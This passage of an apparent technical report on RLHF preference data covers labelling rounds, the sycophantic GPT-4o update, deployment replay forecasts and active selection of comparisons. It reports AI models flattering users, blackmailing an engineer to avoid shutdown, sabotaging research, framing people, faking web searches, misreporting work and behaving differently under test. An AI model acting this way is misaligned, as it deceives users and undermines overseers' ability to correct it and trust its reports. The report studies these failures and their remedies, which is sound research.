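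Repeated testing creates false alarms even with perfect data. A developer who runs one independent test a week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has shifted. Dividing the 5% by 52 brings the yearly risk back to at most 5%, but each weekly test then needs about 1,280 labels instead of 515. Testing once a quarter costs less but takes longer to find a problem. Sequential tests are a compromise, because they let the developer test repeatedly as labels accumulate and set in advance how much of the 5% each test may use. Adding labels until an ordinary test becomes significant does not keep the false-alarm risk at 5%.

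## What developers report from human labelling rounds and deployed models

The developer of the coding assistant can use a statistical test to detect changes in prompts or judgements, but needs other developers' accounts to learn how they coped with such changes. A few accounts, mostly from 2019 to 2023, describe labelling rounds in which people compared responses from successive models. Later accounts cover models that behaved badly in use or in tests. Together, the accounts involve real raters and users, whom most of the training comparisons lacked, but they rarely include a second training run that differed only in its data.

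### Early human labelling rounds

Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels while they trained GPT-2 to write summaries, in order to limit response shift. They used a formula to set how many of the 60,000 labels had to arrive before each training step, and training paused if raters fell behind. Most labels were due early, with three quarters required by the midpoint of training. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, spaced evenly by label count, so at most about 3,000 new labels arrived between one retraining and the next.

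The online model's advantage on Reddit summaries is less certain than the 71% preference reported in the paper's introduction suggests. The results table gives 64%. In the same table, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Extra labels are unlikely to have made the model worse, so a ten-point difference from an even split may be ordinary variation between training runs, and the online model was 14 points above an even split. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a similar gap in an automatic score could be largely noise.

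Collecting fresh labels also did not change the raters' standards. The final model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and raters preferred them to summaries written by people in 96% of the Reddit comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters checked mainly for copying because it was quick. Labels went into training almost as soon as they arrived, so a careless rater could influence the reward model before anyone noticed. The researchers concluded that collecting labels in large batches would be better than a continuous flow because it leaves time to check them.

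Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, made that change. They sent raters large batches and retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, 64,832 comparisons by the end. The pairs mixed summaries from the current policy with others from the initial policy, from people and from simpler methods. The researchers also gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and reported back on their work. Raters then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. (Ziegler and colleagues' 46% was for choices among four summaries, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

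The interval between batches varied because the researchers kept revising how they collected data and trained their models. They also used much larger models than Ziegler and colleagues had. The models' summaries were much better, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the batches.

One of their experiments shows why a reward model can't be used indefinitely. They trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked human raters to compare the results with the reference summaries. As the policies moved further from their starting point, the summaries improved and then got worse. For the policies that had moved furthest, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with a simulated rater also happens with human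 raters.

Other measurements from the project suggest limits to what new labelling rounds can fix. The larger reward model, trained on Reddit posts, agreed with raters on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, and raters agreed with one another on 66.9%, so the change of subject left little for new labels to correct. But when a rater had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model preferred the better version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The model was still biased towards longer summaries after every batch of labels.

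Refreshing the responses can also change the prompts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a model summarised passages of a book and then summarised its own summaries. Labellers compared outputs from the current best policy over many rounds. Above the lowest level, a model had written the text to be summarised. This was usually the best model available, so each better policy changed the next round's prompts.

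Later developers ran more rounds. Lambert mentions 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2 (2023), an average of about 100,000 of its 1.4 million new pairs per stage. Lambert takes the reports on Llama 2 and on early versions of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, as signs that repeated rounds improve the final model. They may well do so, but each round adds more labels as well as fresh responses, so we can't tell from the improvement between models how much each contributed.

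### What developers disclose now

It is hard to tell how much of these older pipelines is still in use. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has published its full human preference data along with the method of collecting it. The largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons and use AI labels or an existing reward model. The balance between human and AI labels for the leading models is unknown. Developers also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do, which changes where human effort enters training.

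OpenAI and Anthropic have given partial accounts of their own practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the data for making Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat-based RLHF data. Anthropic has since added AI-written documents and example conversations, and more varied training environments.

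Neither account reports how many comparisons people made, how often the company collected new ones, or how many labels came from AI. Preference data was evidently still in use in 2025, but an outsider can't tell how closely it matched the outputs of the models it was used to train.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

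The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the votes probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

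Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Changes that are harmless alone can still be harmful together, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a flattering answer and a plain one start out equally likely, the combined reward scores the flattering answer 0.1 lower, and $\beta=0.1$. The ideal policy then gives the flattering answer at odds of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37 to 1. Now suppose three changes each raise the flattering answer's reward by 0.06. With any one of them, the flattering answer still scores lower, and its odds are 0.67 to 1. With all three, it scores 0.08 higher, and its odds are 2.2 to 1.

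OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting signals. The offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and in an A/B test, the small share of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI chose to rely on the positive test results over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

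The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. A policy trained to earn thumbs-up votes should do well on that measure, much as an overoptimised policy scores well on its own reward model. The expert testers were a more independent check because they judged the model by other standards.

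This case suggests that collecting feedback from users may not solve distribution shift. ChatGPT's own users cast these votes, so their prompts and tastes should have been closer to deployment than those of hired raters, but each vote recorded a reaction at one moment. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may welcome encouragement to quit a job and judge the same answer differently a month later. More votes of the same kind wouldn't reveal this judgement shift within one person.

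The votes may not have been the main cause, though. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Or the harm may have come from diluting the main reward signal, in which case a different new signal could have done similar damage. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report a run with the votes removed in either statement, so we don't know whether the same update would have behaved well without them. It also didn't publish sycophancy rates for the versions before and after, so the size of the change is unknown. The episode does show that a serious failure can pass offline tests and an A/B test and reach a very large number of users.

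OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, offer some versions to volunteers first, and revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. For the coding assistant, the equivalent of a vote might be an engineer accepting a patch. Checking whether the patch is still in place a month later would take longer but probably give a better signal.

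### From chat training to agent tasks

Anthropic found a gap between chat and agent tasks similar to the coding assistant's. In 2025 its researchers tested models in fictional dilemmas as agents with tools such as email. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: training meant to make the model harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had generalised badly, or the harmlessness training had not covered situations of this kind. They concluded that the third was the main cause. The vast majority of Claude 4's harmlessness data came from chat without tools, which had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat.

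They tested remedies mainly by training Claude Sonnet 4 further. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three sets of scenarios, designed to elicit blackmail, sabotage of research or framing a person for a crime.

| Additional training data | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that reason about ethics | about 3% |
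| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Chat advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

The first remedy used scenarios that closely resembled the test's, and the assistant resisted temptation in every one. This almost completely closed the gap between training and test prompts but helped little. Changing the answers helped far more. The researchers generated them with extra instructions to think about ethics, then removed the instructions before training.

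The advice data suggests that chat data can improve behaviour on agent tasks if what the model learns from it carries over. This data contained only conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, yet 3 million tokens of it did as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. The benefit nearly disappeared without the rewriting step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. The absence of tools from Claude 4's training data may therefore have mattered less than what the model learned from the example answers.

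The researchers also tried using the preference model from Claude's RLHF to select good answers to the agent scenarios, but this worked even worse than the selection that reached 15%. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated on good behaviour in such situations. A developer who uses an old chat reward model to label coding responses takes the same risk.

In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers also added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat-based training environments, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agent scenarios improved somewhat faster during training. This is some evidence that varying the prompts helps even when the tasks stay the same.

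The evidence for what caused the original failure is weaker than the evidence for the remedies. One reason the researchers give for rejecting other training as the cause is that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. But the runs they describe used environments aimed at harmlessness, so those runs provide little evidence about training on coding or other skills. The remedies' success doesn't establish the cause either, because good examples could also counteract habits that a model had picked up elsewhere. For one such habit, the researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

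Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the test without that training. Once a developer trains on a test's distribution, a good score on that test is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. All of these rates come from invented dilemmas, so they don't estimate how often a deployed model would misbehave.

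### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer can reduce the guesswork by testing a new model on what users actually asked the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, do this at OpenAI in five steps:

1. Sample conversations at random from the current model's deployment and cut each one off after a user's message.
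2. Have the candidate model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before.
4. Have a grading model count each known kind, and treat its rate as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and real rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. It covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, though it had updated the method after the model's release. The median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5. For a forecast of 10 cases in 100,000 responses, an error of that size means the real rate is 15 or about 7.

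The usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no support for their hypothesis that replay would beat the simplest forecast, that every rate stays the same. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds and no better on average. They point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 comparisons where rates had changed substantially. However, that subset favours replay, because a forecast of no change will do badly on cases selected for having changed.

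Replay's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. When the researchers applied replay retrospectively to GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, their audit found it. So replay can reveal a new failure and still badly misestimate how common it will be in a later model.

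To find the source of such errors, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let $r(A\to B)$ be the misbehaviour rate when model $A$ answers prompts from model $B$'s deployment, and $r(A)$ the rate in $A$'s real deployment. The forecast's error then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The factor $r(5.4\to5.2)/r(5.4\to5.4)$ compares old and new prompts on the same model, so it measures the effect of prompt shift. The remaining factor measures how faithfully the replay reproduces real conditions, such as web searches. The two effects can cancel, so a forecast can be exactly right by luck if old prompts double a rate and the simulation halves it.

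Most of the large errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That figure is a useful measure of prompt shift between successive versions of one product, but developers can't use it to predict what will happen when a chat model moves to code. Misbehaviour rates also varied from week to week within a single deployment, often by more than they changed between models. Changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the most recent conversations.

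Real prompts also make a test harder for a model to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each conventional test. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would therefore be less likely to change its behaviour in a replay.

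Replay is still unlikely to reveal very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The results also depend on what the graders check for. Replay would have tested the sycophantic GPT-4o on realistic prompts, but it would have caught the flattery only if someone had defined it as a problem or the open-ended search had found it. Because the graders are also models, the method doesn't measure whether users' judgements have changed.

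Replaying a coding request is harder because the response depends on files, commands and network services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees worked with its coding agent, and had another model imitate the tools' replies. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool replies and read-only network services. The imitation and the check both relied on GPT-5.4, so they could miss the same flaws.

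A developer with no deployed product might start from public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Forecasts from about 100,000 of these conversations were surprisingly close for ordinary chat failures, even though two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as misreporting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large. Such ratios are unstable when a behaviour is rare, but forecasts for these six kinds were also significantly worse on a measure that allows for sampling noise.

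OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts also leave out business customers, conversations with attached files, traffic from other companies' software, and users who don't allow training on their data. Many of the coding assistant's users would fall into one of those groups, so its developer would probably need to run a small pilot with consenting engineers. The developer could replay their requests and also use them as prompts in the next labelling round.

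## Experiments on choosing which comparisons to label

A pilot with consenting engineers would give the developer of the coding assistant real requests, but it would also produce far more pairs of patches than raters could judge. If the assistant writes 16 patches for one request, they form 120 pairs, and the budget may cover labeling only one. Active learning means using what a model has already learned to choose the next examples to label, in the hope of needing fewer labels than random selection would. The published results conflict, partly because researchers have used the labels for different purposes.

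### What one label adds

Let $q$ be the chance that a rater picks the first response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one label's Fisher information about the reward difference is

$$I(q)=q(1-q).$$

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. With $n$ labels on the same pair, the variance of the estimated difference is about $1/(nI)$, where $I$ is the Fisher information per label. $I$ is 0.25 at $q=0.5$ and 0.09 at $q=0.9$, so the pair at $q=0.9$ needs 2.8 times as many labels for an equally precise estimate.

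This favours close pairs, but finding out which response wins a close pair can take many labels. A majority vote needs about 270 labels to be right 95% of the time at $q=0.55$, and about 15 at $q=0.7$.

A prediction of 50% can also mean two different things. Suppose two reward models fit the existing labels equally well. On one pair, both predict 50%. On another, one predicts 90% and the other 10%, so the average is again 50%. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a measure that separates these cases, the expected information gain:

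$$\text{gain}=H(\bar p)-\overline{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The information gain is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average of their individual entropies. The gain is zero for the first pair because both models already predict that raters will split evenly, so another label would only record noise in the raters' choices. The gain is 0.53 bits for the second pair, out of a maximum of one bit for any comparison.

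Some pairs are uncertain because the responses hardly differ. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative. The paper's rule ranked "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair, and "positive" against "Neutral." as the most informative.

Labelling a pair may teach the reward model a lot but do little to improve the policy. For example, two patches that both fail to compile may differ in ways no rater has judged, but the assistant should write neither. Comparing responses to a request that almost no engineer sends is similarly unhelpful. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, prove a bound on the policy's loss in which uncertainty about the reward in a situation matters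 only to the extent that the best policy would visit that situation. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so their method favours uncertain situations that can lead to the situations the current policy values most. Their labels are rewards for single steps, not comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, apply a similar idea to preferences, directing queries to the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy.

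### Selection rules as procedures

Optimal experimental design treats the reward model as a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. It takes four steps:

1. For each candidate pair, compute the feature difference $z$.
2. Add up $q(1-q)\,zz^\top$ over the pairs already labelled, which gives an information matrix $H$.
3. For each unlabelled pair, compute $z^\top H^{-1}z$, the variance of its predicted reward difference.
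4. Choose the next pair and repeat.

D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $H$, which shrinks the region of plausible reward models. Its one-step version picks the pair with the largest $q(1-q)\,z^\top H^{-1}z$. G-optimal design is the method behind Kim and colleagues' two-round sampler, and a simple version of it picks the pair with the largest variance. If raters have compared only answers without headings, both rules will soon pick a pair in which only one answer has headings.

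Zhao and Jun (2026) object in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that these rules depend on the width of a confidence interval but not its location. If the estimated reward difference is 3, give or take 2, the developer already knows which response wins. If it is 0.2, give or take 1, the interval is narrower, but either response could win. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the margin of error and selects the pair with the highest result for labeling. In this example it selects the second pair, which scores 0.8, over the first, which scores −1.

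Disagreement-based rules use several reward models instead of the variance formula. Asghari and colleagues sample 16 responses to a prompt, have 100 small scoring heads predict the winner of every pair, and send raters the pair on which the predictions vary most.

Thompson sampling adds randomness to the choice of comparisons. For each response, the developer draws a plausible score based on the reward model's estimate and its uncertainty, then picks the response with the highest draw. The developer draws again to pick the response to compare it with. This sometimes selects responses with uncertain scores, but rarely ones that are almost certainly bad. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines randomised exploration with optimal design. Its method updates only occasionally because asking a person for feedback at every step is impractical.

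*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) adds two rules for choosing pairs of responses that differ widely in quality. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) takes the highest-scoring response from one set of draws and the lowest-scoring response from another. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose difference could be largest, measured as one response's upper confidence limit minus the other's lower limit.

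In a Swiss tournament, a format from chess, every player faces an opponent with a similar running score in each round. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, propose a version for choosing comparisons called Swiss InfoGain. It pairs items at random in the first round, then chooses pairs with the highest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that one item beats the other, and stops when no informative pairs remain.

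These rules can choose different pairs from the same information. Suppose the reward model scores the bare Git command at 0, the command with a sentence at 1 and the guide at 0.4. The standard errors are 0.2 for the first two and 1 for the guide, which raters have rarely seen.

| Rule | Pair selected |
|---|---|
| One-step D-optimal design | Bare command, guide |
| Largest disagreement | Bare command, guide |
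| Zhao and Jun's greedy rule | Bare command, guide |
| Swiss InfoGain | Bare command, guide |
| Thompson sampling on pairs | Sentence version, guide |
| DeltaUCB | Sentence version, guide |
| DRTS | Most often bare command, sentence version |

Comparing the guide with either the bare command or the sentence version would help estimate the guide's score, since the other two scores are fairly well known. The choice between these comparisons matters more for DPO training data, because the bare command and the guide may both be worse than the sentence version.

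### Choosing the rater

A label's value also depends on who gives it. Zhao and Jun mention a 2024 method by Liu, Shi and Sun that extends D-optimal design to raters with different levels of expertise. A developer who models expertise this way can score every combination of response pair and rater and choose the best.

Suppose a rater's reliability $\kappa$ multiplies the reward difference, as in the models of careless raters described earlier. One label then carries information $\kappa^2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is now that rater's own chance of picking the first response. On an even pair, a rater with half the reliability supplies a quarter of the information, so it takes four of their labels to replace one. If the true difference is 4, the less reliable rater supplies more information. A rater with $\kappa=1$ picks the better response 98% of the time and supplies 0.018, while one with $\kappa=0.5$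 picks it 88% of the time and supplies 0.026, because occasional mistakes reveal how large the difference is. Close pairs should therefore go to the most reliable raters.

This calculation treats disagreement as error. If a minority of engineers prefers patches without explanations, a method that assumes one true reward may rate them as unreliable and stop sending them comparisons. The developer should estimate reliability from repeated labels by the same person or from questions with known answers, not from agreement with the majority.

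### Accurate rankings from fewer labels

Zhao and Jun aim for a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair of a fixed pool. They compare their greedy rule with a G-optimal one on a simple problem with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small reward difference $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a difference of 1. The G-optimal rule spreads labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, while the greedy rule needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the G-optimal rule needs 10,000 labels and the greedy rule needs 200.

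About half of those 200 labels go to the one close pair, where a wrong ranking would lower the reward by only 0.1. A developer who mainly wants a better policy might prefer to leave that pair unresolved.

They also tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They kept a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model frozen, trained only a linear scoring layer on its features, and revealed the recorded labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while choosing the closest pairs started slowly and caught up. When the trained reward models were used to pick the best of eight new responses, two larger reward models also gave higher scores to the greedy rule's choices, although some confidence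 intervals included zero.

In a separate test on artificial data, choosing the closest pairs did much worse than the other methods. It kept choosing from 40 hard pairs that differed in similar ways and learned little about the rest.

Swiss InfoGain's reported saving in comparisons is larger, but its test was further from language models. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 items with hidden values and measured how closely each method's estimates correlated with those values. Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs with a Bradley–Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to reach a higher correlation.

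With 2,500 comparisons, each item appears about 50 times. At the same rate, 10,000 patches would require 250,000 comparisons. RLHF datasets often compare a response only once and rely on the reward model to generalise from the response's text. The simulation did not include this kind of generalisation. Tournament pairing therefore suits a small, fixed set of items, such as a few dozen candidate answers to an important request. Each round must also be labelled before the next can be paired.

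### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues tested ways of choosing comparisons to train a policy as well as a reward model. For every prompt in UltraFeedback, 30 open models from 12 families wrote responses. An ensemble of small networks on a frozen language model estimated each response's score and uncertainty, and a selection rule picked two responses to compare. The label came from a large language model that had rated each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers then updated the ensemble and moved on to the next batch of prompts.

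They compared the rules by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model on each finished dataset. The DPO column below averages four benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2 and tests of school mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions. Gains are in percentage points over the starting model, and the researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for DPO and 2 points for the reward model as noise.

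| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's method | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Largest uncertainty | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Thompson sampling on pairs | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

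The paper claims equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labels. DPO training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by UltraFeedback's method, or by the older adaptive rules. The reduction in labels was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection.

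The table seems to contradict the argument for close pairs, since DRTS and DeltaUCB favour pairs whose winner is easy to predict. But DPO uses each pair as a training example as well as a measurement. At the start of training, every label pushes the policy equally hard towards the winning response. If the better response wins with probability $q$, the average push in its favour is proportional to $2q-1$, which is 0.8 at $q=0.9$ and 0.1 at $q=0.55$. Ordinary Thompson sampling found good responses but paired them with other good ones, so its labels gave DPO little direction. Pan and colleagues found that widening the quality gap added little, but they didn't test pairs of nearly equal quality.

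The fixed pairing of two Qwen models gave the largest DPO gain without any judgements, by assuming that the larger model's response was better. Much of DPO's gain on these benchmarks therefore didn't depend on learning anything new about the judge's preferences, which complicates the claim about labels. But the fixed pairing produced a poor reward model and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO, whereas DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best methods with both.

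More than half of DRTS's advantage over random pairs comes from AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the answers. The experiment did not reduce the amount of judging, because the researchers had the judge score all the responses beforehand so that they could compare many selection rules. A developer who paid people to label only the selected pairs would need fewer labels but would still have to generate 30 responses to each prompt.

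### Selection during training, and studies where random did as well

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the largest reduction in labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human rater. Their method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched one trained offline on 200,000 labels.

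That tenfold saving comes partly from choosing pairs and partly from continual updating, since a version that updated just as often but chose two of the 16 responses at random also did much better than offline training. With continual updating, performance collapsed partway through until the researchers added a small positive constant to each training signal. At 64 labels per update, using 20,000 labels takes about 312 updates, or six years at one update a week.

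The paper also projects that a million selected labels would match a billion offline ones. This is a guess about scaling, because it extends fitted curves to 5,000 times the size of the largest offline dataset in the experiment.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from using a selection rule instead of choosing comparisons at random. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO and online AI feedback. Their rule first chose the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward. For Qwen3-1.7B, with a strong reward model as the judge, win rates were about 50–60% whether pairs were chosen by the rule or at random. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the rule did worse than random selection.

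Active selection did help when training was prone to collapse. On harmlessness data, random selection cut Gemma-2B's average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The benefit was much smaller for the stronger models, and it didn't come with meaningfully higher win rates.

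Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. Oh and colleagues consider this hard to justify, but their labels came from models and arrived quickly. If human raters take a week to return a batch, a few extra hours of computing hardly matter. The stronger objection is that the labels for selected pairs were no better than those for random pairs.

Both DeltaUCB and the rule that Oh and colleagues tested select for large predicted differences, but only DeltaUCB clearly helped. One likely reason is that DeltaUCB had responses from thirty models of very different sizes, which gave it much more to choose from than several samples from one policy. That can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues' method also helped while selecting among one policy's responses, though it used a separate reward model with its own estimate of uncertainty.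 *ActiveDPO* (2025) also reports that its selection rule beat others in the last few iterations. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, so a better one might still help.

For the coding assistant, a selection rule is worth testing against random selection before the developer commits to it. The developer could split one batch between the two methods, train a reward model on each half, and test both models on the same randomly chosen pairs.

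### Savings with human raters

All the savings above were measured with automated or previously collected labels, rather than with people labelling pairs as they were selected. The labels came from an AI judge in ActiveUltraFeedback, a reward model in Asghari and colleagues' experiments, and a formula in Swiss InfoGain. Zhao and Jun used human judgements from an existing public dataset, with one fixed label per pair.

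The savings could be smaller with live raters. Close pairs take longer to judge, and a rater who sees only close pairs may tire or start to guess. If a rule halves the number of labels but each selected pair takes twice as long, the developer pays for the same number of hours. Large-gap pairs may be quicker to judge, which would favour DRTS and DeltaUCB, but testing this would require recording raters' time as well as their choices.

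### Selected pairs are not a sample of deployment

Pairs chosen for training also give a misleading estimate of average quality. Suppose the reward model agrees with engineers on 75% of easy pairs, which make up 90% of traffic, and on 55% of hard ones. Its agreement across all traffic is 73%. If the developer labels 500 easy and 500 hard pairs, agreement on that set is 65%. Compared with an earlier random sample, this looks like a serious shift, even though neither the traffic nor the model has changed.

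The developer can correct this by recording the probability $s_i$ with which the rule selected each pair. With $a_i=1$ when the reward model agrees with the rater and 0 otherwise, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat a=\frac{\sum_i a_i/s_i}{\sum_i 1/s_i}.$$

Here each easy pair had a 1 in 18 chance of being chosen for labeling and each hard pair had a 1 in 2 chance, so their weights are 18 and 2, and the weighted estimate returns to 73%. The unequal weights reduce precision, so the 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 610 equally weighted ones.

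The correction fails for pairs that the rule could never select. DeltaUCB, largest disagreement and Zhao and Jun's greedy rule always take the top-ranked pair, so every other pair in a given pool has no chance of being selected. Thompson sampling can select more of the pairs, and the developer can estimate their probabilities by repeating the draws. It is simpler to choose some pairs at random. If 200 of 1,000 labeled pairs were chosen at random, the developer could use those alone to estimate agreement to within about six percentage points.

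Choosing pairs by their text doesn't systematically distort the fitted rewards if the reward model can represent raters' preferences exactly. If it can't, the model fits the selected pairs better than others, just as a model trained on an old dataset better fits the responses common in it. Adaptive selection also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because earlier labels influence which pairs are chosen next. To keep its guarantee, the theoretical version of Zhao and Jun's method collects new labels for all the pairs chosen in its main rounds, which doubles the labelling for that stage. The practical version used in their experiments skips this step.

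A selected set can also go out of date faster than a random one. Asghari and colleagues note that a pair's expected value changes as labels arrive, since the model may already have learned what it would have learned from that pair. If the developer chose pairs to settle whether the bare command or the sentence version is better, those pairs will be of little use once the assistant mostly writes guides. ActiveUltraFeedback offers some reassurance, because its selected pairs worked for a policy and a reward model that weren't used to choose them. But those models trained on the same prompts and the same judge's labels, so the result doesn't show how well pairs chosen for today's coding assistant would work for its successor.

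## Human labels against AI labels at equal cost

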